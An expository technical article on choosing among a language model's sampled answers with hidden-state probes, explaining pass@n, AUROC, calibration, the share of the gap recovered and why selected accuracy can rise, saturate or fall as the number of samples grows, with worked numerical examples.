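# How the accuracy of probe-selected answers changes with the number of sampled responses

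## Sampling many answers and choosing one with a probe

Probe selection is a method for getting more accurate answers from a language model. The model generates several responses to the same question, a small classifier (the probe) uses numbers computed inside the model to estimate how likely each response is to be correct, and the system returns the response with the highest estimate. It is one form of best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of responses. Other forms choose the response using a second language model, software tests or a vote.

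Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probe selection as a diagnostic to test whether a model's internal numbers separate right answers from wrong ones even when its output is wrong. Later researchers have used it as a practical tool, largely because it takes little compute. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a scorer with about 180,000 parameters for a model with three billion. The separate scoring models they compared it with had roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters.

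### Why one question gets both right and wrong answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the text so far passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. These vectors are the model's hidden states. From the last layer's vector at the final token, the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

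p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. As the temperature T rises from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the first candidate's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.64 to 0.45, because a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across the candidates.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same response every time under fixed settings and numerical conditions. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to the probabilities. In the toy case at T = 1, it draws a token other than the most probable one about a third of the time. Each drawn token joins the text and all later probabilities depend on it, so a single early difference can lead to a different answer.

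This procedure does not check answers against external facts. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high-probability response is typical, not necessarily correct. The greedy response can be wrong when a less probable one is right, and vice versa.

The mix of right and wrong answers varies by question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses at temperature 1 to each question in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and grouped the questions by the answers the model gave. On some questions, the model was mostly right but occasionally wrong. On others, it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once. Some questions drew a right and a wrong answer at similar rates, and others drew more than ten different answers, sometimes including the right one. A good selector can improve accuracy on a question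 only if at least one of the 30 responses is right.

### Training the probe and using it

Researchers first collect labelled responses. They have the model answer questions with known answers, then mark each response right or wrong using either automatic matching rules or another language model. The amount of data is modest by the standards of the field. Guo and colleagues used 6,000 questions per dataset with eight responses each, and Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained on responses to 10,000 TriviaQA questions.

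Next, they run each response through the model and record the hidden state at one chosen layer and one chosen token. Call this vector h. The probe turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The vector w holds one weight for each component of h, and b is a constant. This is ordinary logistic regression. Fitting it means finding the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss, usually with an added penalty that keeps the weights small, and leaves the language model unchanged. The loss is −log p for a correct response and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. An incorrect response with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3, compared with 0.9 for one with a score of 0.6, so confident mistakes affect the weights most.

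For a new question, the model samples n responses, the probe computes p for each, and the system returns the response with the highest p. Because the sigmoid is increasing, this is also the response with the largest w·h. The constant b and the sigmoid are needed only to interpret the score as a probability.

In one variant, *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) applies probes to the calls that language models make to outside software and adds the greedy response to the pool of sampled ones. Scoring each candidate with this method takes one extra pass through the model.

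Anyone building a probe has three main choices to make:

- The layer. Most researchers try many and keep the one that does best on validation data; Xi and colleagues got the best results about 60–65% of the way up the stack, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), a comparison on other text tasks, found that the customary final-layer reading was never the best one.
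- The token. *LUMOS* (2026) reads the last token of the response, Xi and colleagues the last token before the answer begins, and Orgad and colleagues the last token of the answer itself (the end of "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut), while Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, averages over token positions, and Guo and colleagues learn a weight for every token and read all layers at once.
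- The classifier. A small neural network can replace the linear formula, but *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) saw no meaningful gain from one on a different task (choosing filters for a document search), and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a reason to stay linear: a simple probe is more likely to read what the hidden state encodes than to learn the task on its own.

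The most important precaution is to keep all responses to a given question on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe can learn features of particular questions and look better than it is. Kirin reports that this error, among others, inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

### The measures on a small example

Take an invented question: which river flows through Seville? The correct answer is the Guadalquivir. Suppose that greedy decoding gives "Guadiana", a different Spanish river, and that five sampled responses and their probe scores look like this:

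| Response | Answer | Correct? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guadalquivir | yes | 0.61 |
| 2 | Guadiana | no | 0.78 |
| 3 | Guadiana | no | 0.14 |
| 4 | Guadalquivir | yes | 0.72 |
| 5 | Guadiana | no | 0.35 |

The same answer can get quite different scores, because the hidden state depends on all the text that came before it.

Greedy accuracy is the share of questions that the greedy response gets right, which is 0 here. Single-sample accuracy is the average accuracy of one randomly sampled response. Two of the five responses here are correct, so it is 0.4. Pass@n is the share of questions on which at least one of n samples is correct, so pass@5 is 1 here. No selector's accuracy can exceed pass@n, because a selector can only return one of the sampled responses.

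Majority voting returns the most frequent answer and needs no probe. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) credits it to Wang and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as self-consistency. On the Seville question, majority voting returns "Guadiana" by three votes to two, and probe selection returns response 2. Both are wrong.

The probe still ranks these responses better than chance. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains six pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, and the correct one scores higher in four, giving an AUROC of 0.67. This is a within-question AUROC, because both responses in each pair answer the same question. Pooled AUROC also compares responses to different questions, and its value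 can be very different.

Calibration is a different property. A probe is well calibrated if, among responses with scores near 0.7, about 70% are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Xi and colleagues compute it by sorting responses into ten equal-width score bins, taking the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of responses in each bin. In the example, responses 2 and 4 share a bin with an average score of 0.75 and one correct response out of two, a gap of 0.25. The other three responses are each in a separate bin, with gaps of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.14. The ECE is about 0.28. With only five responses, that figure is mostly noise, and real evaluations use thousands.

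Exchanging the scores of responses 2 and 4 leaves the ECE unchanged, since both scores fall in the same bin. It raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.83 and changes the selected answer from wrong to right. Neither measure determines the accuracy of selection, which depends only on whether the highest-scoring response is correct.

### What happens as n grows

Pass@n cannot fall as n grows, because an extra response never removes a correct one from the pool. If each response to a question is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one correct response among n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Across a whole benchmark, pass@n rises more slowly than the average p suggests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) describes a model that solves problems in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The solve rates for the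 individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of them.

Iyengar writes the accuracy of the selected answer as the probability that the pool contains a correct response, multiplied by the probability that the selector picks a correct response given that the pool contains one. The first probability rises with the number of sampled responses, n, but the second can fall because each extra response could be a wrong answer that gets the top score.

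The Seville example shows how much can hang on this. Draw n of the five responses at random, let the probe choose among them, and average over all possible draws:

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@n | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Selected accuracy, original scores | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Selected accuracy, top two scores exchanged | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
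| Average of the two | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the original scores, accuracy rises slightly at n = 2 and then falls steadily, because larger samples are more likely to include response 2. If the top two scores are swapped, accuracy keeps rising as n grows. On a benchmark with one question of each kind, accuracy would rise quickly at first and then change very little.

With a real probe on a real benchmark, selected accuracy can change in three ways as n grows. It may keep rising, perhaps while staying well below pass@n. It may level off, which is known as saturation, and further samples then cost money without improving accuracy. Or it may fall even though the winning score keeps rising. This is called overoptimization, and it happens when choosing the highest score increasingly selects responses that score well but are wrong.

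In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) distinguish four ways accuracy on a single problem can change as the number of samples, n, grows: it can rise steadily, fall and then rise, rise and then fall, or fall steadily. The change from one sample to two does not show whether accuracy will rise or fall at large n. In their analysis, that first change depends on whether a correct response usually outscores an incorrect one, while the trend at large n depends on whether correct or incorrect responses produce the most extreme scores.

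## Measuring how much of the gap the probe recovers

Selected accuracy alone says little about how well a probe selects. An accuracy of 60% is excellent if the samples contain a correct response on 62% of questions, and poor if they contain one on 95%. A fairer measure compares the improvement from selection with the largest improvement that any selector could have made:

share of the gap recovered = (selected accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (pass@n − baseline accuracy)

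The baseline is the accuracy without selection. A share of 1 means the probe selects a correct response whenever one was sampled, 0 means selection leaves accuracy unchanged, and a negative share means selection lowers accuracy.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call the same ratio oracle-gap recovery. The oracle is an imaginary selector that always knows which responses are correct. They had GPT-5.4 nano attempt each of 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight solved 79.0%. Their selector, which used language models as judges rather than a probe, reached 76.4%, so it recovered 9.4 of the possible 12 points, or 78.3%. On 89% of the tasks it failed, all eight attempts were wrong, so a better selector could have added little.

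Dividing 76.4 by 79.0 gives a higher figure, 97%. This is the chance of picking a correct response when the pool contains one, the second factor in Iyengar's product. Random selection would score 0 on the share of the gap recovered but about 85% on this measure, because on many tasks almost any response is correct.

Many papers on probes print the accuracies but not the share, which readers then have to calculate.

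### The choice of baseline

Single-sample accuracy and greedy accuracy are both reasonable baselines, but they can differ widely. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* that pass@1 is single-sample accuracy, not greedy accuracy. At temperature 1, a response of several hundred tokens has many points where an unlucky draw can lead to a wrong answer.

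Take an invented model with a greedy accuracy of 60%, a single-sample accuracy of 50% at temperature 1, and a pass@10 of 80%:

| Selected accuracy at n = 10 | Share, single-sample baseline | Share, greedy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 25% |
| 58% | 27% | −10% |

In the second row the probe recovers a quarter of the gap by one measure and does harm by the other. Rewriting the definition shows why the lower baseline always gives the better-looking result:

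share = 1 − (pass@n − selected accuracy) / (pass@n − baseline accuracy)

The numerator is the number of points the probe failed to recover, which does not depend on the baseline. A lower baseline only increases the denominator.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. Single-sample accuracy is the expected accuracy of choosing at random from the same pool, so comparing against it isolates the probe's contribution. Greedy accuracy is what a user could get by generating only one response, so it is the better guide to whether sampling and selecting are worth the extra computation.

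The greedy response is usually not in the pool, which complicates its use as a baseline. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a paper on choosing among five candidate programs, calls a task recoverable when the reference output is wrong but some candidate is correct. If the reference is one of the candidates, the share of recoverable tasks equals the gap. A separate greedy response may be right on some questions where every sample is wrong, and the gap is then smaller by the share of those questions. At small n the gap can even be negative. The invented model has a pass@1 of 50%, ten points below its greedy accuracy, so the share of the gap recovered would be meaningless at n = 1. Adding the greedy response to the pool, as in *Getting the Parameters Right*, removes the problem.

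With either baseline, the share is a net figure. A probe that beats greedy decoding by five points may have corrected 5% of the answers without introducing any errors, or corrected 12% and introduced errors in another 7%. The difference matters to a user who cares about consistency.

### Estimating the curves from one pool

Sampling fresh responses for every value of n would be expensive. Researchers instead sample one large pool of N responses per question and calculate what smaller samples would have produced. (Most papers write k where this text has n, hence "pass@k" and "best-of-k".)

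If c of the N responses are correct, the estimate for one question is

pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the proportion of all possible samples of size n that contain only wrong responses. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, averaged this estimate over questions, and credit it to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

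The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any n responses from the pool are a fair sample, so each subset of n gives an unbiased estimate, and averaging over subsets reduces the noise. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/N)^n, is too low on average because it allows the same wrong response to be drawn twice. With two correct responses in six and n = 2, it gives 0.56 instead of 0.60.

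Estimating selected accuracy also requires the ranking. Earlier researchers drew n responses, took the one with the highest score, repeated this several times and averaged the results. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, a method for training language models to score solutions, replaced the random draws with an exact average over all subsets. Sort the pool by score, highest first, and let a_j be 1 if the response at rank j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

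best-of-n = Σ_j a_j · C(N − j, n − 1) / C(N, n)

The response at rank j is selected only if it is in the draw and the other n − 1 responses all come from the N − j ranked below it. This happens in C(N − j, n − 1) draws. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already given the formula in an appendix.

The V-STaR version assumes that no two responses have the same score. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, gives every response in a tied group the group's average correctness, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. Ties can matter a lot when scores are coarse. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues scored solutions to school mathematics problems one at a time, the rate of ties for the top score rose from 56% to 93%, and the recovered share fell. Probe scores are much finer, but the sigmoid pushes high scores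 close together, and in a common 16-bit number format, scores above about 0.9998 round to 1. Ranking by w·h, before the sigmoid, largely avoids these ties.

### A worked example with six responses

Suppose a pool contains six responses to one question and, sorted from highest to lowest probe score, their correctness is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 means correct. The probe has ranked a wrong response above both correct ones.

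For n = 2 there are 15 possible pairs. The response at rank 2 wins the four pairs that match it with something lower, and the response at rank 3 wins three. Selected accuracy is therefore 7/15, or 0.47. The same calculation for every n gives:

| n | Chance that the top response is not drawn | Chance of a correct response among the draws without it | Selected accuracy | Pass@n | Share of the gap (single-sample baseline) |
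|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | −25% |
| 6 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | −50% |

Selected accuracy is the product of the second and third columns. If the draw includes the top response, the probe selects it and the answer is wrong. Otherwise, one correct response in the draw is enough, because the probe ranks the remaining five perfectly. Going from one response to two helps because the chance of drawing a correct response rises faster than the chance of drawing the top response. From n = 4 onwards, every draw without the top response contains a correct one, so larger samples only make it more likely that the top response is included.

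The correct response scores higher in six of the eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. This gives a within-question AUROC of 0.75, which is decent by the usual standard. Three of the four incorrect responses score below both correct ones, but the fourth scores above both, so the probe selects it and selected accuracy is zero.

When n equals the pool size, here 6, there is only one possible draw, so the estimate for a single question must be 0 or 1. It is 0 for this question, but six new responses from the same model might not include such a misleading one. The estimator is right on average over many pools, and a benchmark curve is informative because it averages over many questions, some of which end at 1 and some at 0.

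### How the ceiling grows

The denominator of the recovered share depends on how fast pass@n rises, which the average solve rate predicts poorly. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27% on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, but it solves only 61% of them in ten tries.

A simplified benchmark shows the mechanism. The model solves two thirds of the questions on 40% of tries and the other third on 1% of tries, which again averages 27%. After ten tries per question, it has solved 99% of the easier questions but under 10% of the harder ones, so pass@10 is 69%. Pass@100 is 88%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the harder third.

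On real benchmarks, solve rates vary continuously, and at large n the share of questions left unsolved depends on how many have solve rates close to zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a theorem for this, adapted from work by Schaeffer and colleagues. If the density of solve rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−b). Halving it then takes twice as many samples if b = 1 and four times as many if b = 0.5, because a smaller b means a greater concentration of very hard questions.

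In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured how pass@n, which they call coverage, changes with up to 10,000 samples per problem, using models that are now old. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on one try to 57% on the same benchmark. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Most curves roughly followed coverage ≈ exp(a·n^b), where a and b are fitted constants (this b is not the one in the theorem), but some fitted badly.

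For Llama, the unsolved share fell by a factor of 11, from 17.1% to 1.6%, while the number of samples grew by a factor of 100. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 in the theorem. The estimate is rough because 1.6% of 128 problems is two problems.

Coverage can level off below 100%. All the Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples. In the analysis by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, coverage tends towards the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving. On SWE-bench Verified, increasing the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Such a small gain does not prove that coverage is near its limit, because the model may have a tiny chance of solving some of the remaining tasks.

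The pass@n estimator works only when the pool holds at least n responses. For larger n, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a distribution of solve rates to the observed counts of correct responses and use it to calculate pass@n. They spend more of their samples on the hardest questions because pass@n at large n depends heavily on whether the model solves a question 0.1% of the time or never, and hardly at all on whether it solves one 25% or 75% of the time. This method extrapolates only pass@n, which is the ceiling on selected accuracy. Predicting selected accuracy beyond the pool also requires a model of how the scores of correct and incorrect responses are distributed.

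### Why the share can fall while accuracy rises

Brown and colleagues also tried to pick out the correct answers, using majority voting and a reward model (a separate model trained to score responses) but no probes. On the MATH problems above, going from 100 to 10,000 samples improved selected accuracy by 0.91 points at most, from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar's figure of 27% comes from the same released samples and can serve as the single-sample baseline. The recovered shares, calculated from the two papers, are:

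| Samples | Selected accuracy | Pass@n | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.50% | 82.9% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 41.41% | 98.44% | 20% |

Accuracy rose, but the selector recovered a smaller share of the gap. That share falls whenever the selector recovers a smaller fraction of the added gap than it did of the earlier gap. Here the ceiling rose by 15.5 points and accuracy by 0.9, so the selector recovered about 6% of the added gap.

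Some decline is to be expected, because the questions that enter the gap at large n are ones the model rarely answers correctly. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, ten samples contain about four correct responses, and the probe can select any of them. If it solves a question once in a thousand tries, a thousand samples contain about one correct response, and the probe has to score it above about 999 wrong ones.

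Overoptimization requires selected accuracy itself to fall, so a falling share is not evidence of it. The share also does not always fall, at least over a short range of n. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues compared mathematics solutions in pairs, their selector recovered between 77% and 80% of the gap at n = 2, 4 and 8.

### Sources of error

Small test sets are probably the most common weakness. Brown and colleagues used 128 problems each from MATH and GSM8K (school mathematics). *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) used 128 MATH problems and 64 science questions, with up to 256 solutions to each. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±9 points with 128 questions and ±12 with 64. Sampling more responses per question doesn't remove the part of this error that comes from the choice of questions. Iyengar split 140 programming problems into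 random halves and found that true success differed by up to 8 points between them.

Dividing by the gap magnifies errors in the measured accuracies. If the gap is 12 points wide, an error of 2 points in selected accuracy moves the share by 17 percentage points. In experiments by Sunkaraneni and colleagues on a set of hard formal proofs, selection raised the success rate from 19.5% to 25.0%, against a ceiling of 32.3%. That works out to 43% of the gap, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Because the accuracies in the ratio come from the same questions, some of their errors cancel. A sensible way to get a confidence interval is to resample the questions many times and recalculate the share each time.

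A smooth curve can look more precise than it is, because its points usually all come from the same pool of responses. Kazdan and colleagues show that estimates of pass@n from one pool are not independent across n and do not have equal variances. Selected accuracy has the same dependence, so a single misleading response, like the top one in the six-response example, lowers the whole curve. The overlap between subsets also grows with n. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 128 responses and reported results up to n = 64, where two random subsets still share half their responses on average. Brown and colleagues show the spread over 100 random subsets as an error bar for their selectors. At n = 10,000 all the subsets are identical, so the spread is zero even though the result could still change with new samples or new questions.

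Pass@n also counts lucky guesses. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Le and colleagues stop at 32 samples partly for this reason. Lucky guesses raise pass@n but give a probe little to detect, so the share of the gap it recovers looks smaller than it should. The problem may be slight when answers are open-ended. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning in 105 GSM8K responses with correct final answers and found it sound in 96 of them.

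Three of the other nine came from a problem with a wrong answer key. The problem is to find a gambler's average loss over three races, and the key gives $3 instead of $3.50. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to match the key in 10,000 attempts. The smaller 8B model sometimes matched it and was marked correct. Tests of computer programs are unreliable in other ways. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program, and that on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems the tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

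Wrongly accepted responses inflate the ceiling more than they inflate the selected accuracy. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong responses at random, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one of 100 responses to a question the model can never solve. The one response that the probe selects still has only about a 1% chance of being accepted, unless the probe tends to select the kind of error that the grader misses. As n grows, the measured gap therefore widens and the recovered share falls, even if the probe is no worse at selecting correct responses.

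Choosing the probe's layer on the test questions has the opposite effect. Suppose that 32 layers are equally good and that the measured accuracy of each has an independent error of about two points. The best-looking layer will appear about four points better than it is. The real bias is smaller because all the layers process the same responses, which makes their errors correlated, but it still inflates the probe's measured accuracy. It affects only the numerator, because pass@n does not depend on the layer. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting results on another avoids this bias. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) applies the same principle to candidates with several noisy scores each. With three scores, it uses two to pick the winner and the third to evaluate it, then averages over the three ways of assigning these roles. The token position, the sampling temperature and n itself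 also need to be chosen on separate questions, because reporting accuracy at whichever value did best on the test set introduces the same bias.

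## The formula that sets the shape of the curve

On a single question, selected accuracy depends on the number of sampled responses n, the chance p that one response is correct, and how much the probe's scores for correct and incorrect responses overlap. Iyengar combines the three in an exact formula that assumes responses are independent and no two have the same score.

### Deriving the formula

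The probe selects a given one of the n responses and gets the right answer if that response is correct (probability p) and the other n − 1 responses all score lower.

Let Y be the score of a random correct response. Let H(y) be the share of all the model's responses to the question, right and wrong, that score below y. One other response scores below Y with probability H(Y), and n − 1 independent ones all do so with probability H(Y)^(n−1). Since Y varies, the formula uses the average over its possible values, written E[·]. Any of the n responses could win but only one can, so their n equal probabilities add up:

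P_n = n · p · E[H(Y)^(n−1)]

Because of the exponent, only correct responses with extremely high scores contribute to accuracy at large n. A correct response that scores higher than 90% of all responses has a 39% chance of outscoring nine others and almost no chance of outscoring 99. One that scores higher than 99% of all responses has a 37% chance of outscoring 99 others.

The formula gives the expected results in two extreme cases. If scores are unrelated to correctness, H(Y) is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the average of H(Y)^(n−1) is 1/n and P_n equals p for every n. If every correct response outscores every incorrect one, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is pass@n.

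Iyengar's proof contains another form that is easier to picture. The precision at a given score is the share of responses with that score that are correct. Selected accuracy is the average precision at the winning score. On average, the winning score is at the 50th percentile of all scores when n = 1, the 90th when n = 9 and the 99th when n = 99. The accuracy curve is therefore a smoothed version of precision from the middle of the score range to the top. As n grows, accuracy approaches the precision at the very highest scores, or top-score precision, if precision settles to a single value there.

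### Two probes with the same bins

With real data, it is convenient to sort the scores into bins. Let R_b be the share of responses in bin b or any lower bin. The winner comes from bin b if all n responses fall in bin b or lower, but not all of them fall below b. This gives

P_n = Σ_b (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) · precision_b

where R_(b−1) is zero for the lowest bin. The formula breaks ties within a bin at random.

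Suppose that p is 0.40 and that two invented probes, A and B, spread the responses over three bins in the same proportions:

| | Low bin | Middle bin | High bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Precision, probe A | 0.222 | 0.524 | 0.615 |
| Precision, probe B | 0.222 | 0.643 | 0.231 |

With four samples, all four fall in the low bin with probability 0.45^4 = 0.04, and all four fall in the low or middle bin with probability 0.87^4 = 0.57. So the winner comes from the low bin 4% of the time, the middle bin 53% and the high bin 43%. Weighting probe A's precisions by these chances gives an accuracy of 0.55. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

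| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is from the high bin | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Pass@n | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Accuracy, probe A | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, probe B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Probe A's accuracy keeps rising but levels off far below pass@n, eventually recovering only 36% of the gap. Probe B's accuracy rises at first because winners from the low bin become rare. It peaks near 0.46 at n = 3, then falls because more winners come from the high bin, where most responses are wrong. By n = 16, it is well below the accuracy of a single random response.

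### Accepting or rejecting instead of ranking

A system can also use the probe as a filter: accept every response above a fixed threshold and return one of the accepted responses at random. Let s be the chance that a response is accepted and a the chance that it is both accepted and correct. If the system gives no answer when nothing passes, and this counts as a failure, then Iyengar's formula for its accuracy is

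S_n = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The factor a/s is the precision of the accepted responses, which doesn't change with n. The other factor is the chance that at least one response passes, which can only rise as n grows, so accuracy cannot fall.

If the threshold lies between the low and middle bins, probes A and B have identical curves, because s is 0.55 and a is 0.30 for both. Accuracy is 0.30 at n = 1 and 0.52 at n = 4, and it approaches 0.55 as n grows. At n = 16, filtering is slightly less accurate than taking the top score for probe A (0.55 against 0.61) but almost twice as accurate for probe B (0.55 against 0.28).

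At n = 1, filtering can only lower accuracy, because it sometimes discards a correct answer and there is no other answer to use instead. Iyengar scored attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with a language model, not a probe. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to single attempts lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Choosing the top-scoring attempt beat the best of three fixed thresholds at every n, by 4.4 points at n = 16.

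*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), implies a formula for how much filtering can raise accuracy. If the system keeps sampling until a response passes, accuracy exceeds p, the share of all responses that are correct, by p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/s. Here s is the share of all responses that pass, TPR is the share of correct responses that pass, and FPR is the share of incorrect responses that pass. Probes A and B both have a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 42%, which gives a gain of 0.145.

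Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared this limiting gain with the gains measured for 144 pairs of language models, in which one model solved problems and the other judged the solutions. The limiting and measured gains matched considerably better with ten attempts than with three, as expected of a limit.

### Why AUROC does not fix the limit

For two samples, the formula simplifies to

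P_2 = p + p(1 − p)(2·AUROC − 1)

where AUROC is the within-question AUROC. Together with p, it determines the improvement from one sample to two, but not the rest of the curve. Probe A has an AUROC of 0.68. A third probe with precisions of 0.152, 0.718 and 0.231 in the same three bins has the same AUROC, and so the same accuracy of 0.49 at n = 2. But its accuracy tends to 0.23 and probe A's to 0.62.

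Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, express the whole accuracy curve in terms of the ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC. For each possible threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of correct responses that score above it against the share of incorrect responses that do. Very high thresholds correspond to the part near the origin, where almost nothing passes. If F is the share of incorrect responses above a threshold and ψ(F) the share of all responses below it, then

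P_n = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF

with F running from 0 to 1. This is Iyengar's formula approached from the other side: it calculates the chance that an incorrect response wins and subtracts it from 1.

As n grows, the integral depends only on the part of the ROC curve near the origin. If the curve has slope m at the origin, accuracy tends to mp / (mp + 1 − p). Probe A puts 20% of correct responses and 8.3% of incorrect ones in its high bin, so its slope is 2.4 and its limit is again 0.62. Probe B puts 7.5% and 16.7% there, so its slope is 0.45 and its limit is 0.23. If some correct responses score above every incorrect one, the limit is 1. AUROC averages over the whole curve, so the part near the origin barely affects it.

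Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy on a question can fall only if the ROC curve is not concave. A concave curve never gets steeper as it moves away from the origin, so precision never decreases as the score rises. Probe B's curve is not concave between its middle and high bins. With a concave curve, sampling until one response passes a threshold is at least as accurate as taking the top-scoring response for the same average number of samples. If probe A accepts only responses in its high bin, its accuracy is 0.615 after an average of 7.7 samples, compared with 0.58 for the best of eight. The drawback is that the number of samples varies between runs.

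### Why small n is a poor guide to large n

Suppose one response in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than all the others. Ten samples have about a 1% chance of including such a response, which is too small to affect accuracy noticeably. With 1,000 samples the chance rises to 63%, and the probe always selects such a response when it appears.

Dorner and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. For any scorer whose accuracy tends to a limit below 1, and any n, they construct two other scorers whose accuracies match the original's as closely as desired up to n, but then tend to 0 for one and 1 for the other. Assuming a concave ROC curve rules out the limit of 0 but still allows the limit of 1.

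The problem also arises with real scorers. Dorner and colleagues had language models rate solutions to GSM8K problems. On one problem, accuracy was almost the same with different raters up to n = 3 but very different at larger n. Over the whole test set, a 4-billion-parameter rater and a 32-billion-parameter rater did equally well at small n, but a clear gap opened as n grew.

Ruling out rare, high-scoring errors takes a lot of data. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) prove in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that guaranteeing an accuracy curve up to n samples to within ±ε requires a number of responses at least proportional to n/ε. This holds even if the correctness of every response is completely predictable from the question and the score. For n = 64 and a margin of about three points, n/ε is 2,048.

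### What the tails of the scores imply

Yano and colleagues work out the limit when the scores of correct and incorrect responses each follow a normal distribution:

| Standard deviation | Mean | Accuracy tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Larger for correct responses | Any | 1 |
| Larger for incorrect responses | Any | 0 |
| Equal | Higher for correct responses | 1 |
| Equal | Higher for incorrect responses | 0 |
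| Equal | Equal | p |

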